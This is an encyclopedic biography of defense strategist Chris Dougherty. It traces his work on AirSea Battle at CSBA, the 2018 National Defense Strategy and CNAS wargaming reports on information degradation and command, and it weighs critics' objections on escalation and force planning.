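# Chris Dougherty: a career in US defense strategy and wargaming

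## Education, Army service and early work on AirSea Battle

Chris Dougherty is an American defense strategist who studies how the United States might deter or fight a war with China or Russia. He served in the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment, worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy at the Pentagon, and then became a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The author note to CNAS's *Why America Needs a New Way of War* (2019) now lists him as a former senior fellow.

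CSBA and CNAS are defense think tanks outside government that publish research for officials, legislators and journalists. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Dougherty worked between his jobs at the two, is the mainly civilian staff that advises the US defense secretary on policy, strategy and budgets. Much of his work has been force planning, which means deciding how large a military should be, what it should consist of, and which wars it should be sized to fight.

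Force planners need some picture of those wars. They get part of it from operational concepts, which describe how forces would fight a particular kind of campaign, and part from wargames, in which people play opposing sides and set rules determine the consequences of their decisions. Wargames are useful for revealing people's habits, though they are poor forecasts. In CNAS's *How the U.S. Military Fights Wars Today and In the Future* (2019), the transcript of a panel discussion, Dougherty said that military planners playing a wargame produce a solution that is about 90 percent the same every time.

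Defense One, a news site that has published his commentary, dates his Pentagon service to 2014–2018. In the table, "undated" means that his biographies don't give a date.

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | Airborne infantryman, 2nd Battalion, 75th Ranger Regiment, US Army |
| Undated (both complete by 2011) | Bachelor's degree, University of Washington; master's degree, Johns Hopkins University |
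| Undated (CSBA reports name him from 2010 to 2012) | Research, writing and wargames at CSBA |
| 2014–2018 | Strategy and force development staff, Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| By March 2019; end undated | Senior fellow and co-lead of the Gaming Lab, CNAS |

### The Rangers and two degrees

The 75th Ranger Regiment is light infantry that trains for raids and for seizing airfields, often by parachute. Dougherty's battalion was at Fort Lewis, Washington, according to a conference biography from C4ISRNET, a defense-technology outlet. He left the regiment in 2000, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

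Dougherty earned a bachelor's degree, summa cum laude, from the University of Washington's Henry M. Jackson School of International Studies and a master's, with distinction, from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). His biographies differ on the subjects. The one CSBA printed in Gunzinger and Dougherty's *Outside-In* (2011) lists "Security Studies" for the first degree and "Strategic Studies" for the second, while C4ISRNET lists "international studies" for both. Both schools have "international studies" in their names, which may explain the difference.

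### Contributor and co-author at CSBA

According to his CSBA biography, Dougherty did research, wrote, and ran wargames for the center's strategic studies program, focusing particularly on weapons that keep American forces at a distance. He also contributed "extensively", in the biography's words, to five of the center's monographs, including the two that introduced AirSea Battle, a concept for joint Air Force and Navy operations in the western Pacific.

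The monographs themselves show a more modest role for Dougherty. *Why AirSea Battle?* (2010) lists only Andrew Krepinevich, then CSBA's president, on its title page. Its longer sequel, *AirSea Battle* (2010), has four authors: Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, "with" Mark Gunzinger, Krepinevich and Jim Thomas. They thank Dougherty and Eric Lindsey in the acknowledgments for research support, which could mean anything from checking missile ranges to drafting whole passages.

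The idea of AirSea Battle originated outside CSBA. The U.S. Naval Institute traces it to a 1992 paper by James Stavridis, then a Navy commander, and to wargames that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment ran in the early and mid-1990s. By mid-2009, a joint Air Force and Navy group was working on the services' own version. The services said so little about it publicly that Prescott (2012), in *AirSea Battle As Presently Conceived*, still treated the two CSBA monographs as the principal reference point. For a couple of years, debate about AirSea Battle had to focus mostly on the text Dougherty had helped research.

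### The problem and the proposed campaign

For decades, American forces had generally gone to war by moving in strength to bases near the enemy, stockpiling supplies there in safety, and starting the fighting when they chose. Van Tol and colleagues thought China was buying the means to disrupt each of these steps. Anti-access weapons threaten large fixed targets, chiefly forward bases, while area-denial weapons threaten moving targets, chiefly ships. Strategists abbreviate the two together as "A2/AD".

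To hit an aircraft carrier far out in the Pacific, China needs more than missiles. It has to find the carrier, track it and pass its position to a launcher, which takes satellites, long-range radars, patrol aircraft and a command network to connect them. With this system working, China could threaten major American warships more than 1,200 nautical miles away, well beyond the unrefueled reach of nearly all the aircraft those carriers would launch. The United States was also at a disadvantage in bases, with a handful of large, effectively undefended sites on isolated islands, while China had some 27 airbases within range of Taiwan alone.

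CSBA's *AirSea Battle* warned of a war that would begin with Chinese attacks on American satellites and networks in the first minutes. China would then fire missile salvos at air bases in Japan and on Guam, and strike ships at sea and supply lines. After that, it would go on the defensive and leave Washington to decide whether reversing its gains was worth it. Delay would favor China at first, because naval reinforcements from the continental United States would need weeks to arrive. American ships would also run low on missiles. An Aegis destroyer, one of the Navy's main missile-defense ships, has 96 launch cells and cannot reload them at sea.

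Their answer is a campaign in two stages. The first starts with the outbreak of war and has four lines of operation:

- withstand the opening attack, by dispersing aircraft, sheltering what cannot move and keeping carriers out of range;
- blind China's sensors and command networks, with cyberattacks as well as bombs;
- suppress the long-range missile forces and other strike systems;
- seize the initiative in the air, at sea, in space and in cyberspace.

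The second stage prepares for a long war. American forces would exploit what they had regained and blockade Chinese trade from a distance, while logisticians kept supplies moving and factories produced more precision munitions. The stages overlap, and some operations would take much longer than others. Denying the East China Sea to Chinese surface ships might take weeks, while neutralizing the submarines might take months.

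Blinding matters most, as a hypothetical example in the monograph shows. In the example, ten missiles can destroy an undefended base, and missile defenses raise the number needed to twenty. If American aircraft have five bases to choose from and China cannot tell which one they are using, it has to fire twenty missiles at each, or a hundred in all. The defenders need interceptors only at the base the aircraft are using. If a good satellite picture shows China which base that is, it again needs only twenty missiles.

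### Would strikes on the mainland lead to nuclear war?

Many of the radars, launchers and command posts on the target list are in China. Van Tol and colleagues therefore assume that neither side's territory will be off-limits, and that American strikes inside China will be authorized from the start. They also assume that mutual nuclear deterrence will hold, though attacks on either side's territory could cause it to fail.

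Their support for the nuclear assumption is thin. They point out that Germany in the Second World War and Iraq in 1991 both accepted defeat without using their chemical weapons, but neither country had a nuclear arsenal, so the comparison is weak. They also ask readers to consider what happens to the concept if an assumption that favors the United States turns out wrong. For this assumption, they answer only that nuclear war would make a discussion of conventional war irrelevant. That is true, but it doesn't address whether the conventional campaign would start a nuclear one.

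T.X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University, proposed an alternative to AirSea Battle in *Offshore Control*, arguing that China's nuclear arsenal restricts how the United States can fight. He would forbid any penetration of Chinese airspace and rely on a distant blockade, stopping supertankers and the largest container ships until economic exhaustion produced a stalemate and a settlement. Steinberg and O'Hanlon objected on similar grounds to war plans that depend on early escalation against the mainland. Critics could also cite the military's own access concept. The Diplomat's *Air-Sea Battle Isn't Misunderstood* (2013) quotes its warning that strikes on an adversary's homeland are especially likely to escalate when the war is far from the United States and nobody has attacked American territory. Most plausible wars over Taiwan would meet both conditions, at least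 at the outset.

Van Tol replied in HRANA's *Defining Air-Sea Battle* that the study assumes China starts the war on a large scale, and that the concept is meant to keep Beijing from ever thinking the moment is favorable. This answers the charge that CSBA had drawn up a plan for aggression, but it does little to answer critics who accept that China fires first and ask what happens after American bombers cross the coast. Another defense, in The National Interest's *How to Have a Big Disastrous War with China*, was that critics had mistaken an operational concept for a strategy or a war plan. Hammes could accept that distinction and still object, because his complaint was that the concept had no strategy to serve.

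Elbridge Colby, then an analyst at the research organization CNA, addressed the escalation problem in *Don't Sweat AirSea Battle*, published in The National Interest. He thought the blockade would fail: it would need help from many countries, including Russia, it would leave allies exposed to Chinese attack, and China might well endure the hardship longer than Americans would. He argued that both sides would have reason to avoid nuclear war, since American stakes would fall short of national survival and China, with a much smaller arsenal, would lose any nuclear exchange. China was also spending heavily on air defenses against conventional missiles, which would make little sense if it intended to answer them with nuclear weapons. Colby thought Washington could reduce the danger further by limiting strikes to areas near the fighting and sparing certain targets, such as leadership sites. He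 still called the remaining risk "entirely and frighteningly real".

Colby's point about air defense is probably his best, because it rests on China's purchases rather than its statements. But the limits he proposes are hard to reconcile with CSBA's version of the concept. Van Tol and colleagues listed mobile ballistic missiles, missile factories and command networks as targets, and saw an advantage in being able to strike deep in China's interior. Colby warned against hitting forces on which the survival of China's nuclear deterrent depends. A campaign within his limits would be safer than CSBA's, but it would leave more of China's missile force intact.

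New Paradigms Forum's *"Air/Sea Battle," Escalation, and U.S. Strategy in the Pacific* answered the objection by arguing that the decision to escalate would fall to China. At the time, China could not make comparable conventional strikes on the American homeland, so after losing its sensors and launchers it would have to either accept the loss or take the enormous step of using nuclear weapons. This is reassuring only to the extent that a government losing a war can be expected to accept the loss.

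The dispute has continued since the AirSea Battle name was dropped. *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China*, a later article from the US Air Force's Air University, criticizes a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, for playing down the chance of nuclear use. RAND has since examined the danger much more closely. Its series *Denial Without Disaster*, whose first three volumes appeared in 2024, includes a full report on how American long-range strikes could lead to Chinese nuclear first use.

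### Iran and directed-energy weapons

Dougherty's name first appeared on a title page with *Outside-In*, which applied the same kind of analysis to Iran. The report is "by Mark Gunzinger with Chris Dougherty", which makes Gunzinger the lead author and Dougherty a co-author. CSBA had used the same wording for the three men listed after van Tol. CSBA's web page for the report, dated January 2012, lists Gunzinger and Dougherty side by side.

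Iran could not match China's arsenal, and Gunzinger and Dougherty expected it to mix advanced weapons with guerrilla tactics. It could threaten Gulf cities with ballistic missiles until their governments refused to host American forces, arm allied militias with guided rockets, and send swarms of small boats and unmanned aircraft into the Strait of Hormuz. They advised American forces to stop massing close to the enemy. Aircraft and ships would pull back beyond Iran's reach and wear down its sensors, missiles and air defenses before establishing control of the air and sea where they needed it, including a passage through the strait. The plan required long-range bombers, unmanned carrier aircraft and more submarine-launched missiles, and they accepted that the money might have to come from forces suited to undefended skies.

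Takshashila's *Iran's Three-Layer Trap*, written after the 2026 American war with Iran, refers to the report while arguing that Iran had adapted the logic of China's approach to its smaller resources and extended it through proxy forces.

The second report to credit Dougherty as an author was *Changing the Game* (2012), written with Gunzinger. It took up a missile-defense problem that *AirSea Battle* had raised. An interceptor usually costs more than the missile it destroys, and a ship can carry only a limited number. High-energy lasers and high-power microwave weapons would offer a nearly unlimited magazine at a negligible cost per shot. Gunzinger and Dougherty wanted the Navy to go first, with a solid-state laser of at least 100 kilowatts to defend ships against drones, cruise missiles and fast attack boats. They blamed the lack of progress on military culture and scarce funding more than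 on immature technology. That explanation is more convincing for large ships than for aircraft and ground vehicles, for which they acknowledged that engineers still had to make the lasers smaller and reduce their power and cooling needs.

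## Pentagon work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy

Dougherty joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2014 and worked in its policy branch for four years. According to C4ISRNET, he was senior advisor to the deputy assistant secretary of defense for strategy and force development. His biographies don't give dates for that position, so he may not have held it for all four years. Elbridge Colby, who had defended AirSea Battle while at CNA, was the deputy assistant secretary in 2017 and 2018.

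The office's duties today include advising on long-term strategy and writing planning scenarios, according to *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development*, from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called. A scenario describes a war the United States might have to fight and the assumptions analysts should make about it. Those assumptions matter because a war with a month's warning calls for different forces from one with three days' warning.

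### The Defense Analytic Guidance

Dougherty's C4ISRNET biography credits him with writing the fiscal 2018 Defense Analytic Guidance. Pentagon leaders use such guidance to tell the armed services how to study future wars before the services request money to prepare for them. According to the biography, the 2018 guidance "revamped the previous force-planning construct", the Pentagon's formula for sizing its forces, and mapped out major reforms to the department's analysis.

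In the 1990s each service made its own assumptions when analyzing possible wars, and its studies tended to favor the forces it already preferred. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had no objective way to choose between more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force. In 2002 the Pentagon therefore set up a shared process, Support for Strategic Analysis. For each possible war, the policy office wrote a scenario, the Joint Staff added a plan of operations and the main forces, and the cost-assessment office worked out the units in detail. The services then ran their own studies from this common starting point.

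*Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the process broke down. Detailed estimates took one to two years per scenario, and the cost-assessment office gave up making them in 2012. The Joint Staff stopped producing its plans in 2015. The services helped write the starting points and used that role to get the forces they favored included. Their studies then found a need for the forces they already planned to buy.

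The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the guidance as a memorandum on June 10, 2016. They acknowledged weaknesses in the department's analytic foundation and wanted analysts to assess risk against the main threats instead of defending predetermined force levels. They also wanted someone to compare the services' proposals as parts of one force, and they told the policy office to choose key assumptions for the services to vary. To show how varying assumptions helps, GAO cites the Air Force, which tested different rates of buying F-35 fighters and found it could reduce risk by holding the rate steady and spending the savings on munitions.

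GAO's account supports the biography on the analytic reforms but does not name a drafter. The biography is the only source for the claim about the force-planning construct.

Three years later, GAO was still reporting most of the same faults, partly because the Pentagon had encouraged the services to test alternatives but had not required them to. RAND's *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* recommended replacing the process rather than patching it. In Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, said that the offices in charge had retreated to separate corners of the building and that "right now, everybody wins." GAO later reported that the Pentagon had revised its key scenarios and set standards for joint analysis.

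### One war instead of two

Defense secretary James Mattis announced the National Defense Strategy in a speech at SAIS on January 19, 2018 (Garamone, *DoD Official*, 2018). Dougherty had earned his master's degree there. The full strategy is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) makes long-term competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's principal priority, ahead of terrorism, North Korea and Iran.

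For about 25 years, planners had sized American forces to fight two regional wars. Under the new standard, a fully mobilized military would defeat aggression by one major power, deter opportunistic attacks elsewhere, and disrupt imminent threats from terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. In peacetime, forces would deter aggression in the Indo-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East.

Colby (2019), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, explained the reasoning. China might seize Taiwan, or Russia the Baltic states, before American reinforcements arrived, and then use missiles and nuclear threats to make reversing the conquest too dangerous. As with AirSea Battle, the starting point was that American forces could no longer count on a safe buildup near the enemy: the war might be lost before they finished it. The strategy's answer has four layers:

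- **Contact:** forces work with allies in peacetime, gather intelligence and resist coercion that falls short of war.
- **Blunt:** forces already nearby, together with munitions launched from afar, delay the attack or stop it outright.
- **Surge:** the decisive forces arrive later and exploit the time gained.
- **Homeland:** forces defend the United States in ways that don't prevent it from winning abroad.

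The strategy depends mostly on the blunt layer. If that layer fails, the surge forces have to fight the war the strategy was meant to avoid, driving out an enemy that has already dug in.

Colby defends the one-war standard by arguing that after a defeat in the main theater, success anywhere else would be "fleeting or futile". A commentary in The Japan Times (2019) accepted that a great-power war would be far harder than anything the military had done in decades, but warned that the United States might lack the forces for two major threats at once. The disagreement is about whether deterrence would hold elsewhere, since North Korea or Iran would have the most to gain from attacking while most American forces were busy with China.

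### The wargames behind the strategy

Pentagon teams extensively wargamed candidate versions of the strategy, according to War on the Rocks, an online defense publication. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Mattis asked RAND to design one game for the purpose, *Hedgemony* (a pun on hedging and hegemony). Players representing the US defense secretary and US allies face Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, and each player must pursue its aims with limited forces and money.

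In *Strategy or Straitjacket?*, Dougherty (2019) recalled a colleague who supported the shift in focus to China and Russia but still found it hard not to intervene in the Middle East during a wargame. The colleague compared it to a toxic relationship.

The finding Dougherty has stressed most is that information, and the systems that collect, send, store and process it, had become the largest American vulnerability in a war with China or Russia. In *Confronting Chaos*, Dougherty (2021) wrote that the wargames and analysis all led to this conclusion, and he gave three reasons for the vulnerability. American forces had come to depend on these systems for almost everything. After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon had designed them for wars against opponents like Iraq, which couldn't attack satellites or networks. China and Russia had noticed, and had built the means to attack the systems early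 in a war.

Dougherty also said he was one of the people who put "information advantage" into the force-planning construct. He said the team chose "advantage" because it suggested a small, temporary edge that both sides would constantly contest, unlike "superiority" or "dominance". But the public summary refers to the military gaining and maintaining "information superiority", the word he said they avoided. The classified text may use "advantage". If so, the distinction was lost in the summary, and readers without a clearance had no way to learn of it.

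His account matches the summary more closely in substance than in vocabulary. The summary's priorities include networks that can survive attack and military education that prepares officers to act when communications fail. But the lesson did not spread widely. In an October 2020 wargame, a red team "ran rings around" American players using the Pentagon's new concept for future war. General John Hyten, who disclosed the defeat, said the concept had assumed information dominance.

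### How much of the strategy was Dougherty's?

According to C4ISRNET's biography, Dougherty led "the development and writing of major sections" of the strategy and developed its wargaming and analytic inputs. The author note to *Strategy or Straitjacket?* calls him "a principal drafter of the force management and planning sections", which is more specific and therefore easier to believe. In the article, he describes himself only as a member of the team that assisted Mattis and his deputy, Patrick Shanahan.

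Outside organizations have also credited him with helping to write the strategy. Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS' Dougherty on New American Way of War Project* calls him "one of the authors", and RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020), a presentation on the game that includes him as a speaker, lists him as a former contributing author. RAND's credit carries some weight because it had worked with the Pentagon on the game, but both organizations may simply have used a description that he or CNAS supplied.

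Colby's biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls him the lead official in the strategy's development and rollout, so he would be the best source on Dougherty's role. In his Senate testimony he praised "a superb team of civilian and military officials", but his account of the drafting names only the leaders above him and Heather Wilson, the Air Force secretary. Colby also confirmed that wargames informed the strategy, but he did not say who prepared them. RAND designed at least one, so Dougherty's "wargaming inputs" must have included work with other people's games.

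Wilson recalled reviewing about the sixty-sixth draft. After that many revisions, even the people involved might struggle to say who wrote a given sentence. There is good reason to accept that Dougherty was on the team and helped draft the strategy's force-planning sections. He may well have led the work on those sections, but the evidence for that comes from his own biographies.

### The commission's criticism and Dougherty's reply

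Congress had appointed a bipartisan commission to review the strategy. Its twelve members included Andrew Krepinevich, who had been CSBA's president when Dougherty worked there. The commission released its report on November 14, 2018, according to the United States Institute of Peace, which supported its work.

In *Providing for the Common Defense*, Edelman, Fox and colleagues endorsed the strategy's focus on China and Russia but objected that it "too often rests on questionable assumptions and weak analysis". They said it didn't explain how the United States would win either the peacetime competition or a war, and found phrases such as "expanding the competitive space" imprecise and unpersuasive. They warned that American forces might be overwhelmed if they had to fight on two fronts, and called the Pentagon's lack of analytic capability intolerable.

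The charge of weak analysis directly concerns the work Dougherty's biography credits to him. It also resembles the complaint that signatories of the 2016 guidance had made about the same analytic process. The strategy's team had to work with that process even though two of the three offices managing it had already abandoned it.

*'Hard Choices' and Strategic Insolvency* (Berger and Eaglen, 2019) continued the criticism, arguing that the force-planning construct did not account for everything the country asks of its military. Eaglen had been on the commission's staff. In his reply, Dougherty treated the article as representative of the wider criticism.

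Dougherty's strongest argument was about the construct. Berger and Eaglen, following a RAND report, had added the peacetime demands to the wartime ones and concluded that the strategy required more than the military could deliver. Dougherty replied that these were separate lists, and the public summary supports his reading. He was less convincing about a second war. He argued that no construct can cover every contingency, so planners should prepare for the worst threats and rely on adaptable forces for the rest. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it does not solve the two-front problem the commission raised.

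Berger and Eaglen also thought that cutting operations in the Middle East would save too little, perhaps a few billion dollars a year. Dougherty replied that a few billion is a lot when most of the budget goes to fixed costs such as personnel. He cited the Navy's plan to save $4 billion to $6.5 billion by canceling the mid-life refueling of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. But the White House had reversed that cancellation, so his example also supports his critics' larger complaint that American leaders won't stick to hard choices. He conceded that discipline was a real problem but denied that it made strategy pointless, because a strategy guides decisions without binding the people who make them. In Defense One, he and Kaleigh Thomas criticized one such lapse, arguing that sending troops back to the Middle East to deter Iran distracted from China and Russia.

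Dougherty did not answer the charge of weak analysis. Colby did not answer it in his testimony either, but he quoted the commission's doubts about how the Pentagon would carry out the strategy and called them "cause for significant concern".

### Against four-year reviews

By 2021 Dougherty was criticizing the Pentagon's whole process for producing strategies. *Want an Agile Pentagon?*, published in Defense One that year, used the software industry as a model. Under the old "waterfall" method, developers collected requirements, passed them to engineers and delivered a finished product that was sometimes already out of date. "Agile" developers release a basic version early and keep improving it with its users.

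Dougherty argued that a defense strategy usually takes at least a year to write and then sits untouched for the rest of its four-year term. It comes too late for a new administration's first budget, and events can make it outdated. The Pentagon released its 2001 review, which had foreseen military competition with China, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Within months of the 2014 review, the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had invalidated its assessment of the world.

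Dougherty proposed "minimum viable strategies," short statements of priorities and tradeoffs that an administration would issue early in its term and then revise. Planning guidance under these strategies would stay permanently in force, with updates every quarter. He expected officials to object that they must coordinate every decision with everyone affected. He argued that smaller, more frequent revisions would lower the stakes of each one, so offices would have less reason to fight.

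The law allows much of this. According to GAO, Congress requires a new strategy at least every four years, and in the years between, the Pentagon must assess whether the existing one needs revision. A stronger objection is that frequent revisions would give opponents more chances to undo a strategy, while ships and aircraft take years to build. Dougherty had seen such opposition himself. In 2019 he wrote that those who stood to lose from the 2018 strategy opposed it at every step, and that its changes might take longer than a five-year spending program. His proposal suits guidance and early budget decisions better than the choice of which war to prepare for.

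### What the 2026 strategy kept

The January 2026 strategy partly changed that choice. According to Berry (2026), in *America can strike anywhere*, it puts defense of the homeland and dominance in the Western Hemisphere first but still aims to deny China control of the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Europe and South Korea are to take primary responsibility for their own defense, with "critical but more limited" American support, so Russia is no longer as high a priority as China.

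Colby is now under secretary of defense for policy. *The Bridge at The Center of The Pentagon* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays Michael McNair's argument that Colby is carrying out the framework of his own 2021 book, in which preventing Chinese dominance of Asia is the core American interest. The debate over how many wars to prepare for has also continued since the 2018 strategy. In *The Next National Defense Strategy*, Hoffman (2025) criticized several proposals to bring back the two-war standard, citing the $36 trillion national debt, and wanted planners to size forces by ranking missions instead.

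## Three CNAS reports on a new American way of war

CNAS launched Dougherty's project, "A New American Way of War", at an event in April 2019. The colleague who introduced him said that debate about the 2018 strategy had focused on budgets and equipment and missed how the military would use them. Dougherty's three main CNAS reports address that gap. In the first, published in June 2019, he described what was wrong with the American approach to war. In the other two, he proposed changes to command (2021) and supply (2023).

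### How China and Russia use time and geography

In the CNAS report *Why America Needs a New Way of War*, Dougherty used "way of war" to mean the assumptions, stated or not, behind American strategy and operations. The current assumptions date from the lopsided victory over Iraq in 1991. He argued that China and Russia had spent almost two decades studying those assumptions while the Pentagon concentrated on insurgents and terrorists. Neither country could match the United States and all its allies, so each planned for a war that wouldn't require it to do so.

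Both plans depend on slow preparation followed by the quick conquest that Colby had described to the Senate. Dougherty added that China or Russia would build up favorable conditions over time before the conquest, and afterward would offer to negotiate while threatening to escalate.

Geography also helps China and Russia. Dougherty (2021) explained in *More than Half the Battle* that Chinese or Russian commanders fighting near home could communicate over secure land lines, while American forces arriving from across an ocean would need satellites and long-range radio. Land-based air defenses and anti-ship missiles would protect the attackers. A local war would also matter more to Beijing or Moscow than to Washington, and fewer countries would have a reason to join it.

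Dougherty saw problems with the two simplest responses. Threatening to escalate may not deter a nuclear-armed opponent that can escalate too. Giving up territory at the start and negotiating later could split the coalition and leave Washington with little bargaining power.

He also thought that many American planners were focusing on the wrong target. In Military.com's *America's Current War Plans for China, Russia Will Not Work* (2019), he compared anti-access and area-denial weapons to a shield, and said that a fighter should look for a way around a shield instead of hitting it with a sword. The reports he had worked on at CSBA, by contrast, gave priority to wearing down those weapons. In 2021 he criticized AirSea Battle by name, calling its blinding campaign "operationally sound" but not credible, because American leaders would rightly hesitate to order widespread strikes on mainland China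 early in a war. The concept's early critics had made a similar argument.

Dougherty deliberately devoted most of the 2019 report to diagnosing the problem. He cited a remark that Mattis liked to attribute to Einstein, that someone with an hour to save the world should spend 59 minutes defining the problem. But a better definition of the problem did little to answer the commission's complaint that the 2018 strategy didn't explain how to win.

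### Attacks on information and command

By 2021 Dougherty had narrowed his focus to information and command, the weakness that the wargames behind the 2018 strategy had exposed. He expected an attack on American sensors, networks and command posts, and called this "information degradation and command disruption".

In CNAS's wargames, most red teams, the players acting as China or Russia, followed a similar series of attacks, which Dougherty called a "script". They jammed communications satellites by beaming radio noise up at them. They cut undersea cables where the cables come ashore, which often left Taiwan, Guam and Hawaii dependent on satellite links that carry less data and are easier to disrupt. Their hackers targeted air operations centers and the networks that US Transportation Command uses to move forces. They also interfered with GPS and used lasers to blind surveillance satellites.

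The American players, the blue team, still had ships and aircraft, but many units could communicate only with others in their line of sight. The force broke up into small groups that fought with whatever weapons they had nearby. Meanwhile the red team could find American ships at long range and coordinate attacks on them.

Red teams also tried to manipulate their opponents' decisions. Russian teams stirred up unrest in Baltic cities such as Narva, in Estonia, and drew local and NATO forces there. The main Russian force then seized part of eastern Latvia almost unopposed. One Chinese team circulated deepfake videos of Taiwan's president surrendering.

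The players held back when they feared escalation. No team physically attacked GPS satellites, and Chinese teams debated at length whether to attack countries that hosted American forces. They worried most about bringing Japan fully into the war. Dougherty's proposals rely heavily on this reluctance.

### Evidence from more than ten wargames

The CNAS team ran more than ten games over 18 months. The scenarios were set around 2030, and most were about Taiwan or the Baltic states. The pandemic pushed the games online, which proved useful because the organizers could control what each team knew and whom it could contact.

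More than eight of the games covered campaigns in the Indo-Pacific lasting from several days to several weeks. Typical losses in them exceeded the combined American and Japanese losses of ships and aircraft at the Coral Sea and Midway, two battles of 1942 in which the two navies lost seven aircraft carriers. Dougherty gives no totals for the games, so the comparison indicates only the scale of the losses. Working networks let long-range missiles find their targets, so they did not prevent the destruction. When the networks failed, both sides scrambled to understand what was happening.

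Chinese and Russian teams gained the advantage in nearly every scenario in which American teams used current concepts. The American teams eventually found workarounds, but usually too late to change the result.

This is good evidence of a weakness in American concepts, but much poorer evidence of how a real war would go. For example, the organizers did not fully work out the political consequences of civilian casualties, which could affect whether allies stayed in the war. Dougherty also wrote that the games did not prove one of his central hypotheses, that a side gains an advantage by coordinating attacks from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. They only indicated that this could be effective.

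The recurring script may reflect Chinese and Russian doctrine, the habits of a fairly small group of Americans, or some of each. Dougherty says he is not a specialist on China or Russia and reads neither language, so he relied on translations and on other scholars. His acknowledgments name about twenty wargaming "regulars", including the Russia analyst Michael Kofman, so the games drew on expertise he lacked. But regular players can develop habits, and Dougherty had said in 2019 that military planners produce nearly the same solution every time.

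### Degradation dominance

Dougherty thought the Pentagon could not recover the information advantage it had in 1991 and should stop trying. His alternative, "degradation dominance", means fighting well enough with damaged information systems while damaging the enemy's in proportion. If China and Russia expected American forces to be able to do this, they would be less confident that a surprise attack on networks could win a war. The name is odd, since he later said the drafters of the 2018 strategy had deliberately avoided the word "dominance".

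His model was night fighting. In Korea and Vietnam, enemies fought at night to escape American airpower and firepower. After Vietnam, the US military bought night-vision equipment and trained intensively with it, until it preferred to fight in the dark. Dougherty wanted it to become equally comfortable with broken networks. He proposed four lines of effort:

- **Create dilemmas about escalation:** spread information systems across more countries and share some with allies, so that an enemy has to widen the war to attack them.
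- **Compete for information in peacetime:** help allies counter Chinese and Russian influence operations, and avoid civilian casualties that those operations could exploit.
- **Fight with degraded systems:** delegate decisions, build networks that can route around damage, and attack the enemy's systems in proportion.
- **Organize and train for disruption:** form standing units from several services that train and deploy together, instead of assembling task forces in a crisis.

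One Baltic game shows how the first line could work. A Russian team attacked the American air operations center at Ramstein, in Germany, and the blue team moved the center's work to Pope Air Force Base in the United States. The Russian players still wanted to disable it but were wary of striking so deep in the American homeland. The move might be harder in a real war. Dougherty later noted that US Central Command's move of its air operations center from Qatar to South Carolina took months of planning.

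The third line requires a change from "tight" to "loose" control. Suppose an Air Force pilot finds a Russian missile launcher that an Army rocket battery could hit. Under tight control, the pilot's request for a strike goes up the Air Force chain of command to a joint headquarters and then down the Army's. Under loose control, the pilot can ask the battery directly. Headquarters still sets the aims of the campaign but no longer approves each strike.

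The analysis firm Group W tested the idea by running a computer model of fighting in eastern Latvia thousands of times. Forces using loose arrangements found more mobile targets and delivered more weapons against them, but gained no significant benefit against fixed targets such as ports and airfields. The gains were fairly modest, since even the tight arrangement scored above 80 percent on each measure. Dougherty concludes only that forces should be able to switch between the two, keeping the tight arrangement for scarce missiles or strikes on Chinese and Russian territory.

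His proposal for deterring attacks on American networks is more questionable. He wanted Washington to announce that it would respond in proportion to any such attack. The policy would authorize strikes on any enemy system involved, wherever it was and even if conventional and nuclear systems were mixed together. He had faulted AirSea Battle for planning strikes deep inside China, but his policy would permit some of the same strikes in retaliation.

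Dougherty differed from van Tol and colleagues in emphasizing less escalatory weapons, such as those that disable a system without blowing it up. His policy applies only after the enemy has attacked, but van Tol and colleagues had also assumed that China would attack first. Dougherty answered that China and Russia already expect attacks on their networks, so a clear policy might reduce the risk of miscalculation. Even with a clear policy, a Chinese commander who lost contact with nuclear forces would have to guess whether the United States meant to disable them.

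### Dougherty's reading of the Hyten game

Four months after the report, Dougherty returned to the subject in *Confronting Chaos*, a response to General Hyten's disclosure that the Pentagon's joint warfighting concept had "failed miserably" in the October 2020 wargame.

Some commentators had dismissed the defeat as unimportant. Dougherty agreed that American teams lose wargames all the time, but he thought this loss mattered. The Pentagon had spent years developing the concept to align the services' thinking and guide their future forces, and in his view it failed because it still assumed information dominance.

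He saw the same assumption in the Pentagon's plan to connect "every sensor to every shooter". The connections would be hard to maintain even in peacetime, and an enemy who got into the network might learn where American forces were throughout the region. Dougherty would settle for keeping enough sensors connected to enough weapons during an attack. He proposed smaller networks that could each keep working locally when long-distance links failed, with translation devices to pass data between them.

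His diagnosis depends on Hyten's explanation of the defeat. CNAS's games support it, but one lost game can't show how much of the result came from the assumption rather than how the two teams played.

### Artificial intelligence

AI has a limited role in Dougherty's concept. It appears in two of the ten measures he listed for fighting with degraded systems.

One measure is to use AI, automation and "bounded autonomy" to reduce commanders' mental load and speed up their decisions. Bounded autonomy generally means that machines act on their own within limits people have set. Loose control creates the need for this measure because junior commanders would have to do work under fire that headquarters staffs do now. Dougherty rejected giving each of them a miniature staff and concluded that the work would have to be automated. He did not claim that existing software could do this, and he recommended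 experiments to learn whether AI could support loose control, help forces switch between loose and tight control, and give small units access to other services' weapons without distracting them from the fight.

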